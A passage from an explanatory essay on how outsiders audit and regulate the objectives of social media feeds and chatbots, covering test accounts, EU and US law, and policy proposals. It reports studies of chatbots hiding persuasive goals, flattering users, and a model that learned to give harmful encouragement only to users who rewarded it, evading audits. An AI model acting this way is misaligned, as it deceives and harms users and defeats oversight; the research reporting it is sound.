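When companies don't disclose these things, outsiders can try to work out the objective from what the system does. Researchers often use scripted test accounts. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, had accounts on TikTok's mobile app watch every video they were shown on one topic, such as cooking. They then copied each account's history to new accounts by replaying the messages the app had sent to TikTok's servers. When they checked, the copies' feeds contained about as many cooking videos as the original's. They could therefore make each copy behave differently and attribute later differences between the feeds to that behaviour.

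A language model can also operate the accounts. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes a method that keeps the model's behaviour fixed while changing an attribute of the imaginary user, so any bias in the model should affect both sides of the comparison equally.

Scripted accounts are much simpler than people, and audit results go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) spent about nine person-months repeating earlier audits and found that the situation had changed significantly in three years. Data obtained under EU privacy law also suggested that TikTok may sometimes have ignored the test accounts' likes and follows.

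Real people can donate their data instead. EU privacy law entitles them to a copy of what a platform holds about them, which they can pass on to researchers. These records show what people watched, including on their phones, but they don't separate the ranking's influence from the person's own tastes. For example, someone's feed may be full of football because they asked for it.

Browser extensions can help reveal a feed's hidden objective because they intercept posts before they appear on the screen. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) explains how an extension can read the posts, score them and display them in a new order. Milli and colleagues used an extension to compare Twitter's ranking with a newest-first list for the same people. But extensions work on websites rather than in phone apps, and many people soon remove them. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a test of five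 alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit, 17,095 people installed the extension and only 9,386 kept it for at least a week.

A platform that occasionally shows people random posts can learn about posts its ranking would have withheld. *When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied logs from a Chinese video app that sometimes replaced one recommended video with a random one from a pool of 7,583. It compared the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos in both sets of logs. On average, people watched about 34% of a recommended video and 13% of a random one.

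The ordinary logs therefore greatly overstated how much of these videos people in general would watch, although seven of the top ten categories were the same in the ordinary and random data. Outsiders can't run such a test without the platform's help. The test also shows what people respond to, not what the company rewards. These logs don't record which video each random one replaced.

### Two feeds that differ in one weight

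Suppose two feeds score posts with the same formula:

score = chance of a like + weight × minutes watched

Feed A gives viewing time a weight of 0.1, and feed B gives it 0.5. The numbers are invented.

| Post | Chance of a like | Minutes watched | Score in feed A | Score in feed B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert | 0.40 | 3 | 0.70 | 1.90 |
| Recipe | 0.30 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Prank | 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 1.10 |

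Feed A puts the recipe above the prank, and feed B puts the prank above the recipe. To learn about the weight (w), an auditor needs a pair like this, in which one post gets more likes and the other holds people longer. Comparing only the concert with the recipe would reveal nothing, because the concert does better on both measures and comes first in both feeds. The recipe and the prank score the same when 0.30 + w = 0.10 + 2w, which gives a weight of 0.2. If the prank comes first, the weight must be above 0.2. Other pairs have different break-even points, so testing several narrows the range of possible weights.

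In practice, the auditor can't see the predictions and has to influence them through test accounts. The auditor could copy an account, then have one copy watch pranks for two minutes and the other for half a minute, without either liking any. If the predictions followed these habits, the shorter viewing would lower the prank's score to 0.15 in feed A and 0.35 in feed B. The prank would stay below the recipe for both copies in feed A, but in feed B it would be above the recipe for the copy that watched longer and below it for the other. The auditor would have to keep everything else the same, including the accounts' location and the posts available.

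However, viewing time can also affect a feed that gives it no weight. A model might predict that someone who watches pranks for two minutes will probably like one eventually. If this raised the predicted chance of a like from 0.10 to 0.35, the prank would overtake the recipe even with zero weight on viewing time. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* found that watching a video had the strongest effect on later recommendations. This shows that TikTok uses viewing time as evidence of what people like, but not necessarily that it is trying to increase viewing time.

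### What behaviour cannot reveal

Even perfect observation of a feed's rankings would not fully determine the formula behind them. Doubling every weight doubles every score and leaves the order unchanged, so an observer can learn only the relative sizes of the weights from a ranking. For the three posts above, any weight on viewing time from zero to just under 0.2 also produces the same order as feed A.

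Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, analyse the same problem for systems that learn from rewards over many steps. Two different reward functions, the rules that assign the rewards, can lead to exactly the same behaviour, and then no amount of data about the behaviour can tell them apart. One way to construct such a pair is called potential shaping:

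new reward = old reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ is the discount factor from reinforcement learning, and Φ assigns any number we like to each state, such as a score for how cheerful a user seems. Each step adds a term for the state it leads to, and the next step subtracts the same amount. Over an endless series of steps, only a term for the starting state remains, which the system can't change. The best strategy is therefore the same whether or not the reward includes these terms for cheerfulness.

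Skalse and colleagues point out that the ambiguity is often harmless. If every objective that fits the evidence leads to the same behaviour, someone who only wants to predict that behaviour doesn't need to choose between them. But two objectives that produce the same behaviour with today's posts may produce different behaviour once a platform adds a new kind, such as AI-generated video. Behaviour doesn't reveal the company's motives either. The company might reward viewing time because it sells advertisements or because it believes viewing time is a sign of enjoyment.

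An auditor can often show that a feed departs from what people want without knowing its exact objective. Milli and colleagues showed this for political tweets without access to Twitter's weights, and an EU official said the European Commission's tests of TikTok "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm", as Martin reported. Working out how to fix a feed is harder without inside access. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), tests that use only a system's inputs and outputs can't examine its components separately or suggest remedies, among other limits.

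### What platforms disclose

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one recommender option that isn't based on profiling, and approved researchers can request non-public data from these platforms to study risks to society.

The law requires platforms to give the reasons for the parameters' relative importance but not to publish the weights. The statements for feeds A and B could therefore both list likes and viewing time, and a reader might not guess that one feed gives viewing time five times the weight that the other does. Platforms put these statements in their terms and conditions, which few people read.

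Outside auditors also check whether the largest platforms comply. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) reviewed some of their reports. YouTube's auditor, EY, said it had compared recommendations before and after changing the user options and found that the options had an effect. TikTok's auditor, KPMG, couldn't get enough evidence about all the changes to the system to determine whether the options had worked properly throughout the period. A user has little chance of finding out what a firm hired by the platform could not. Researchers may not get the data they have a legal right to, either. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly over researchers' access.

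Published code gives more detail. Bekavac and Mayer examined the approximately 615,000 lines of code X released in 2025 by tracing each decision in the finished timeline back to its source. They found 13 places where the running system depended on something missing from the release. For example, all 30 ranking weights defaulted to zero and the real values were stored elsewhere, so the code showed which actions X predicted but not which ones it rewarded.

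X has since published weights for its newer system, so a company can close this gap if it wants to. Publishing a list of numbers wouldn't close other gaps. The 2025 code gave the ranking model data on whether an author had paid for a blue checkmark, but without the trained model nobody could tell whether this ranked the author's posts higher. Grok labelled posts as spam or low quality, but the release didn't define either term.

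Old code can also mislead readers. The 2025 release included filters against posts from "competitor" accounts, but they belonged to a part of the program that no longer ran. Bekavac and Mayer want companies to mark which parts are in use and to update releases whenever the live system changes. Outsiders would still have to trust that the published code is the code the company runs.

Even the actual weights may not show what a company ultimately wants. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), platforms often look for the weights that will keep the most users over the long term, but these are hard to estimate and there is no agreed method. The weights a company uses may therefore be a poor guess at how to achieve its goal. Its internal experiments would be better evidence, because they show which results it looked at before deciding.

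A platform that knows how auditors measure harm could also improve its score without reducing the harm. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) models a platform that replaces harmful items with variants that do just as much damage but score better in the audit. The Commission kept its methods for testing TikTok secret to prevent this sort of gaming, but that means other researchers can't easily check its results.

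### Telling people what a chatbot is for

Some AI developers publish their system prompts (standing instructions to the model) and rules such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Anthropic has published the prompts it gives Claude in its own apps. But neither kind of document shows how much the developer rewards approval during training. A business that builds a chatbot on someone else's model writes its own system prompt and usually keeps it private.

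Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether this knowledge protects people from persuasion. They had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy and was instructed to hide its persuasive goal. One group saw no label, a second saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and a third saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its goal.

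| What participants saw | Change in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| Label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking with an AI. At least 98% of each group correctly said they had been, and nearly 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. People did learn something new from the instructions, even though the researchers had presented every conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

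The experiment can't show which part of the instructions mattered. If it was the order to hide the goal, a campaign that had to publish its prompt could leave that line out. The researchers also chose issues on which people had been fairly easy to persuade. A smaller change of opinion isn't always better, because people may have discounted sound arguments along with weak ones. Still, the result supports telling voters about the bridge toll chatbot's instructions, since they would then know to look elsewhere for the other side's arguments.

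General warnings seem to do less. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a flattering chatbot. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner made them trust the chatbot slightly less, but had no detectable effect on how right they thought they were or on their willingness to make amends. The margin of error still allows for a small benefit, a reduction of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in how right people felt.

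Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may not think a general warning applies to them. Their banner said only that the chatbot "may" flatter, although the chatbot had instructions to take the user's side. Quoting those instructions might have worked better. However, commercial chatbots can learn to flatter during training without being instructed to, and then there are no instructions to quote. Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment is also a reason for caution, because "Sponsored" labels and a warning did not clearly reduce the chatbot's influence.

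### Whether user controls work

People who can steer a feed have less need to know its objective. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) used simulated users to test several ways of getting rid of a topic. The "Not interested" button worked best, removing 88% of the unwanted recommendations from the homepage on average, but it had little effect on the recommendations shown alongside a video. In the paper's survey, 44% of people didn't know the button existed.

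TikTok's "Not interested" button also worked in Kaplan and colleagues' tests. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them and 4.75% for accounts that used the button, about the same as for accounts with no interest in cooking. But users have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video to find the button.

The researchers then had some accounts start watching their old topic again. In 11 of 15 runs, accounts that had only skipped the videos soon got significantly more of them than accounts that kept skipping. This happened in 5 of 15 runs for accounts that had used the button. It isn't clearly a fault, since someone who goes back to watching cooking videos may have changed their mind. It is more worrying when someone trying to avoid sports betting videos gives in one evening. The Commission found that TikTok's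 button stops working after a while, but tests with a few hundred videos may be too short to detect this.

Bluesky, a social network with over 45 million users, lets people choose between feeds that other users have built. Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) analysed 88,302 of these feeds and interviewed 24 creators and two developers of feed-building tools for *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*. Most feeds select posts by keyword, such as "gardening", so their objective is easy to understand. But creators don't have Bluesky's detailed data on how people interact with posts, so they struggle to offer anything as personalised as TikTok. They are also unpaid, and some pay for servers themselves. Letting people choose feeds therefore works well for topics, but it hasn't yet produced many rivals to feeds that learn each person's tastes.

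Language models let people describe the feed they want in ordinary words, but people often leave out things that matter to them. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, asked 400 people to describe the Bluesky feed they wanted. A language model then interviewed some of them about details they might have missed, such as how much sarcasm they would accept in a feed of light humour. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed based on the interview, 29% the one based on their first description, and the rest had no preference. People who revised their descriptions without an interview split about evenly between the original and revised feeds, so the questions seem to have helped more than the extra time.

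Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *PILOT*, had ten people compare three sets of controls. Their experience depended most on whether they could check and correct what a control had done, rather than on how many controls they had. Instagram partly allows this on the page where users can type what they want to see. As Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) explains, the page also shows a summary of the interests the system has inferred, and since June 2026 posts recommended for one of those interests have carried labels such as "From Running".

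These settings change the topics but not necessarily the objective. A woman who asks for more running videos may get the ones likely to keep her watching longest, when she would rather have the ones that help her train. To give her control over the objective, Instagram would have to let her change how much weight its ranking gives to viewing time.

### Why private conversations are harder to audit

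Chatbots are easier to test than feeds in one respect, because an auditor can ask the same question hundreds of times and change one detail. If a chatbot always gave only arguments for the toll, the slant would be obvious, but the auditor couldn't tell whether the operator had ordered the slant or it had come from training.

Test accounts can miss a chatbot's harmful behaviour because the chatbot can respond to everything a person has told it, perhaps over several months, and a test account has no such history. In Williams and colleagues' laboratory study, the model learned to give harmful encouragement only to the 2% of simulated users who rewarded it. If an auditor created 100 accounts modelled on randomly chosen users, there would be a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) that none of them belonged to that group. If the messages from these accounts left out the details by which the model recognised such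 users, adding more accounts wouldn't help.

A chatbot's replies are also harder to judge than a list of posts. Researchers can count the cooking videos in a feed, but they can't tell whether a chatbot flattered a man about his business plan unless they know whether the plan was good.

Donated conversations would solve some of these problems, because they contain the person's real history. But they may include medical details, marital problems and secrets about friends who never agreed to take part. People with the most sensitive conversations are probably the least willing to share them, so a donated collection could miss the cases that worry researchers most. The company can search all its users' conversations for such cases, but outsiders have to rely on what it chooses to report.

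## Changing the objective by law, liability and institutions

Outside researchers can show that a feed departs from what people want, but they can't make the company rank it differently, as regulators sometimes can. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced preliminary findings that TikTok's "For You" feed breaks the EU's Digital Services Act. Officials quoted by Martin said that EU regulators had never before directly challenged the engagement-based recommender system of a major social network, and one of them said the investigation was "addressing a business model".

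### The case against TikTok's feed

The Commission alleges that TikTok causes harm by showing people similar videos repeatedly, not by spreading illegal ones. Its investigators deliberately concentrated on videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. They examined internal TikTok documents and data and studied roughly 20,000 videos, with advice from psychiatrists, psychologists and specialists in system design. In its notice, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the Commission warns that endless videos about sadness, isolation or body image can damage the mental health of vulnerable adults as well as minors.

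Article 34 of the Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create, including those from the design of their recommender systems. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks effectively. The Commission thinks TikTok did neither properly, and it doesn't have to prove that the feed made any particular person ill, which would be much harder.

TikTok's own risk report for 2025, which Isola (2026) examined in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, gives the charge some support. In the report, TikTok accepts that repeated viewing can harm people even when every video follows its rules. It calls this harm "likely" and rates the risk remaining after its safeguards as "medium". Part of its evidence is the number of videos it removed for breaking its policies on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But its safeguard against repetition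 deals with videos it has no reason to remove, so the removals can't show whether that safeguard works.

*EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that the Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to people's explicit preferences, stop using viewing time to choose videos, and make its controls easier to reach. *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the Commission as saying that the algorithm puts viewing time ahead of people's "choice to see less of certain content". The regulator is telling the company to trust the preferences people state over those inferred from their behaviour.

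Dropping viewing time would not end ranking by engagement. Facebook's 2018 formula gave points for likes, comments and reshares instead of minutes, and its staff still warned that publishers were turning to outrage. TikTok could switch to a similar formula. Dropping viewing time would also leave TikTok knowing less about people who watch but never press a button, and it might serve them worse. The change is more promising if TikTok also asks people what they want and uses the answers.

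TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and says it gives users direct control over what they see. It can respond before the Commission makes a final decision, which may take a while and could bring a fine of up to 6% of TikTok's annual revenue. These were the fifth preliminary findings against TikTok, and none has yet had far-reaching consequences for the company, according to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026).

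Two earlier sets of findings in 2026 were mainly about features that make an app hard to put down. In February the Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications, as well as its personalised recommendations (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). In July it objected to infinite scroll and autoplay on Instagram and Facebook, and said Meta had not done enough about the risks to users' mental health (Euronews, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*, 2026). Removing these features would give people more chances to stop, but it would not change what the ranking favours while they continue.

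### The proposed KIDS Act

The Commission also wants to limit engagement ranking for children by law. On 17 September 2026 it published its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* ("Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy"). It still needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

Press accounts disagree about what it would do to ranking. Martin reports that platforms could not rely "solely" on engagement signals when recommending content to children. Rijo (2026), in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*, reports that they would have to drop implicit engagement signals, such as viewing time, for minors altogether. The difference is large, because a rule against relying "solely" on engagement could change very little unless it also set a minimum for the other signals. In the earlier example of two posts about a city's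 budget, a platform that added a survey answer with a weight of 1 would no longer rely solely on engagement, but it would still rank the quarrel above the calm article.

The European Parliament may prefer the stricter version. In November 2025 it passed a resolution on protecting minors online by 483 votes to 82, with 86 abstentions (European Parliament, *Protection of minors online*, 2025). The resolution called for a ban on engagement-based recommendations for minors (press release, *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*).

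Article 9 of the proposal covers the rest of the design. It would bar social media and video platforms from working in ways "intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors" (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*). Because of the words "or likely", a company could not defend itself by showing that nobody meant to create a compulsive product. The rules would apply to every user the platform had not established to be over 18, so some adults would get the protected version until they proved their age.

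The proposal also covers chatbots. When Negreiro and Anaç (2026) reviewed the law in May, the EU had no rules specifically for AI companions. Article 14 of the proposal would require providers to avoid simulating relationships with minors in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", according to Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*. Providers would have to assess the risks before release and, by default, could not use what a minor had said in earlier conversations unless safety required it.

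These duties apply to general chatbots as well as companions. That seems sensible, since children also use general chatbots for companionship. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a French survey in which 14% of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI said they confided in it. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) concludes that policy should not distinguish companions from other chatbots that people use for companionship.

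Roeingh's main objection is that nobody can say where attachment becomes dependency. A chatbot that comforts a lonely teenager is useful, and the same reply may affect a 10-year-old quite differently from a 17-year-old. He adds that Article 14 doesn't expressly address training, the source of much of this behaviour. But the article covers a system's behaviour as well as its design features, so a provider could still be responsible for clingy behaviour that came from training.

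The limit on memory would help less with flattery. In Williams and colleagues' laboratory study, the model used what users said in a single short conversation to identify those who rewarded harmful encouragement, so it didn't need to remember them from earlier conversations.

Adults would get less from these proposals. By December the Commission had also proposed a consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) write in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this act and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Isola expected the consumer law to let people turn off features such as autoplay, but that too would leave the ranking unchanged.

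### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

One EU rule already protects people of all ages. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned certain manipulative uses of AI, and Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, told Tech Policy Press that it applies to all AI systems. An authority has to establish several things:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
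2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, someone takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A chatbot might tell a man that his weak business plan is brilliant. If he invests his savings and loses them, the harm is probably significant, and he may well not have invested without the praise. An effect on behaviour is enough for the second condition, so nobody has to prove that the developer wanted him to lose money. The first condition is harder to meet because the developer may never have intended the flattery, which makes it debatable whether the flattery was purposefully manipulative.

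The chatbot that secretly argues for a bridge toll raises the opposite problem. Its operator plainly has a purpose, but a voter who ends up supporting a toll has hardly suffered significant harm. The same would be true of most voters persuaded by Fung and Lessig's imaginary campaign machine, Clogger. The ban works for systems that seriously injure someone but is badly suited to one that influences millions of people slightly, even though that could decide an election.

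Children have somewhat better protection, because Article 5 separately bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, again where significant harm is likely. According to the children's rights charity 5Rights, the Commission recognises the risks of addictive design in its guidelines on the ban, and warns that chatbots that imitate people may make children emotionally dependent.

### American juries and legislatures

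In the United States, much of the pressure has come from lawsuits. Federal law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so Kaley's lawyers in Los Angeles challenged the design of Instagram and YouTube instead. The jury awarded $6 million, which did not require either company to change its ranking. The sum was also small for companies of this size, since Facebook took in that much about every 37 minutes in 2020.

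Liability can still change an objective if enough plaintiffs win. A company that expects to pay thousands of awards has a reason to count harm when it tests a change. The company can decide how to reduce the harm, so no court has to write a ranking formula. But a plaintiff must trace an injury to a product, which is possible for a young woman with a medical history and years of records but almost impossible for a slow change in a country's politics.

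Settlements can change a product without a verdict, but they may not change how it ranks content. Martin reports that Commission officials said TikTok's recent settlement with Alabama "does not go as deep" into the recommendation system as their own case.

States have also passed laws that restrict ranking directly. In September 2026 California banned personalised feeds and autoplay for under-16s in a package of 13 bills, according to Stanciuc's *California has banned personalised feeds for under-16s* (2026). The package also requires crisis protocols and independent audits for companion chatbots. Another California law requires platforms to get parents' consent before recommending posts algorithmically to anyone under 18. A New York law that stops platforms from using minors' personal data to recommend content takes effect early in 2027, according to MediaPost's *NY Social Media Restrictions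 Take Effect In January* (2026).

The companies are fighting the California laws in court. Meta said that the consent rule would force it to "fundamentally transform its services", according to MediaPost's *Platforms Petition Court To Block Kids Recommendation Restrictions* (2026). MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) reports that in October the state's attorney general told a federal appeals court that personalised feeds are "habit-forming, addictive" and harm children. Google, Meta and TikTok have also challenged the ban for under-16s. In *Banning Personalized Social Media Content Feeds for Minors Is Unproductive and Misguided*, Calvert (2026) calls the ban "deeply flawed on many levels" and wants the courts to block it.

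The constitutional objection is that choosing which posts to show is a form of speech, like an editor's choice of articles. In 2024 the US Supreme Court largely accepted this for feeds that apply a platform's own content standards, but left open whether it also holds for feeds that respond only to how users behave. Zuckerberg and Clegg defend engagement ranking by saying that it reflects what users value, but a feed that merely reflects its users looks less like the company's own speech.

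A ban on personalisation also faces a practical objection, because it removes the engagement objective without putting a better one in its place. A 15-year-old with an unusual interest may depend on recommendations to find anyone who shares it. The newest-first feeds in the 2020 Facebook experiment showed people more posts from untrustworthy sources.

Bans of this kind transfer poorly to chatbots, which have no feed to sort by date. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that many of the nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety copy ineffective social media rules, such as age verification and blanket bans. She prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, though these would do little about a model that flatters adults.

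### A tax on engagement

Lessig would rather change what a company earns from engagement than tell it how to rank. He proposes a tax that is zero until a person reaches a daily limit and then rises quadratically, meaning with the square of the extra time:

tax = k × (minutes over the limit)²

Here k sets how steep the tax is. In an invented example, a platform earns one cent for each minute a person spends on it, the limit is 30 minutes a day, and k is 0.01 cents.

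| Minutes per day | Advertising revenue | Tax | What the platform keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30¢ | 0¢ | 30¢ |
| 60 | 60¢ | 9¢ | 51¢ |
| 80 | 80¢ | 25¢ | 55¢ |
| 120 | 120¢ | 81¢ | 39¢ |
| 180 | 180¢ | 225¢ | −45¢ |

The platform earns the most after tax if the person stops after 80 minutes. Each minute beyond that adds more than a cent to the tax, so the company would have a reason to help people leave. A flat tax of half a cent a minute would not have this effect, because the platform would still keep half a cent from every minute. To apply the quadratic tax, the authorities would only need to know how long people stay, and nobody outside the company would have to see its weights or training rewards.

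Its main weakness is that time is a crude proxy for harm. A platform would pay as much tax on two hours of a language course as on two hours of videos that someone regrets, and many participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment did not want to change how long they spent on their phones. The tax also does not depend on what people see before they reach the limit, so a platform could fill the first half hour with outrage and more advertisements and pay nothing. In the United States, courts might well treat a special tax on media companies as a burden on speech.

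The tax would apply to a chatbot that earns money from advertising and tries to keep people talking, but it would miss almost all persuasion. In Hackenburg and colleagues' large British study, the models changed people's opinions in an average of nine minutes, well within any plausible daily limit. The tax could also penalise useful work, since a programmer may need an assistant all day.

### A duty of loyalty

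Another approach is to require companies to serve their users. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued that companies that collect people's data should owe them duties like those doctors owe patients and lawyers owe clients. A lawyer may charge for advice but may not secretly slant it for their own benefit. A platform under a similar duty could still make money, but it could not rank posts or train a model to serve ends that conflict with its users' own.

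A duty of loyalty comes closest to addressing the wrong that Lessig describes, and it fits chatbots better than feeds. People consult a chatbot much as they consult an adviser, and often can't judge the answer. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, labels did not clearly protect people from a chatbot that promoted sponsored books. Under a duty of loyalty, that chatbot could recommend a sponsored book only when the book suited the reader. The duty could also cover an agent such as Meta's Muse when it buys from a business that pays Meta for completed sales.

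Lina Khan and David Pozen, also legal scholars, objected in 2019 that the directors of these companies already owe a duty to their shareholders. If profit depends on engagement, directors can't be loyal to both shareholders and users. Legislators could address this by putting the duty to users first, as the law puts patients first when a doctor works for a commercial hospital. Loyalty is harder to define when a user has conflicting wishes. A court could reasonably make a feed respect a bedtime that someone has set, but it would struggle to decide whether that person really wants fewer celebrity videos. Loyalty to users can also be bad for others. The feed that Milli and colleagues built from people's stated preferences showed them fewer posts from political opponents.

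The duty would not cover every persuasive chatbot, either. A campaign that runs a chatbot to win votes is not the voter's adviser, and human canvassers owe voters no loyalty. If the campaign presents its chatbot as a neutral guide to the bridge toll, a law could treat the chatbot as an adviser because the campaign invited people to rely on it. If the campaign discloses which side the chatbot is on, voters probably can't demand anything more.

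### Whether machines have free speech

Many of these proposals could fail in American courts if a machine's output has the same protection as a person's speech. Lessig argues that it need not. Someone who types a letter on a computer is still the speaker. But when a system produces words that no person chose or could have foreseen, Lessig thinks legislators should be free to decide how much protection those words deserve. This would remove an obstacle to laws that change an algorithm's objective, though it would not change any objective by itself.

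The argument applies more easily to chatbots than to feeds, because people wrote most of the posts that a feed ranks. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida took a step in this direction by declining to hold, at that stage of a case about a teenager's death, that Character.AI's output was speech.

The main objection is that freedom of speech also protects listeners. If chatbots' answers had no protection, a government could ban answers that criticised it, and hundreds of millions of people would lose a source of information. Legislators could reduce this danger by regulating what companies reward models for rather than the opinions in their answers. But a rule against rewarding a model for "divisive" answers could still amount to censorship.

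Lessig's distinction is also of little help with campaigns. The operator of the toll chatbot chose the position it argues for, even if the model generated every word, so a court could reasonably treat the chatbot's messages as the operator's own speech. The machines most like Clogger might therefore keep the strongest protection, because a person clearly wanted the result.

### Citizens' assemblies

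Lessig does not expect governments to fix the feeds in time, since he thinks corporations can block almost any law. His fallback is to move some decisions away from the feeds and into citizens' assemblies. An assembly brings together perhaps a hundred people, chosen by lot to resemble the population. They hear from experts and advocates on each side, question them, discuss the issue in small groups and vote on recommendations. Ireland used an assembly of 99 citizens before its 2018 referendum on abortion. The assembly recommended liberalising the law, and about two-thirds of voters then chose to remove the constitutional ban.

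Members have time to hear an argument out and answer it, and nobody earns more if members get angry. The method doesn't depend on knowing any system's objective, so it offers some protection from chatbots as well as feeds. But members go home between sessions, and some will ask a chatbot about what they heard.

The usual objection is that a hundred people cannot replace an electorate. Everyone else still gets their news from the usual sources, and governments can ignore recommendations they dislike. In Ireland, millions of voters with their own feeds made the final decision. A binding assembly vote would protect a decision more fully, but most citizens would then have no direct say in it.

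A small assembly might also be easier to influence than a country. Changing ten members' minds could reverse a close vote, and a campaign could give each member far more attention than it could give an ordinary voter. Organisers would probably need to keep members' names private until the vote. The organisers also influence members by choosing the experts and the reading, much as a ranking algorithm determines which posts users see. But all members see the same selection and can ask for a witness the organisers left out.
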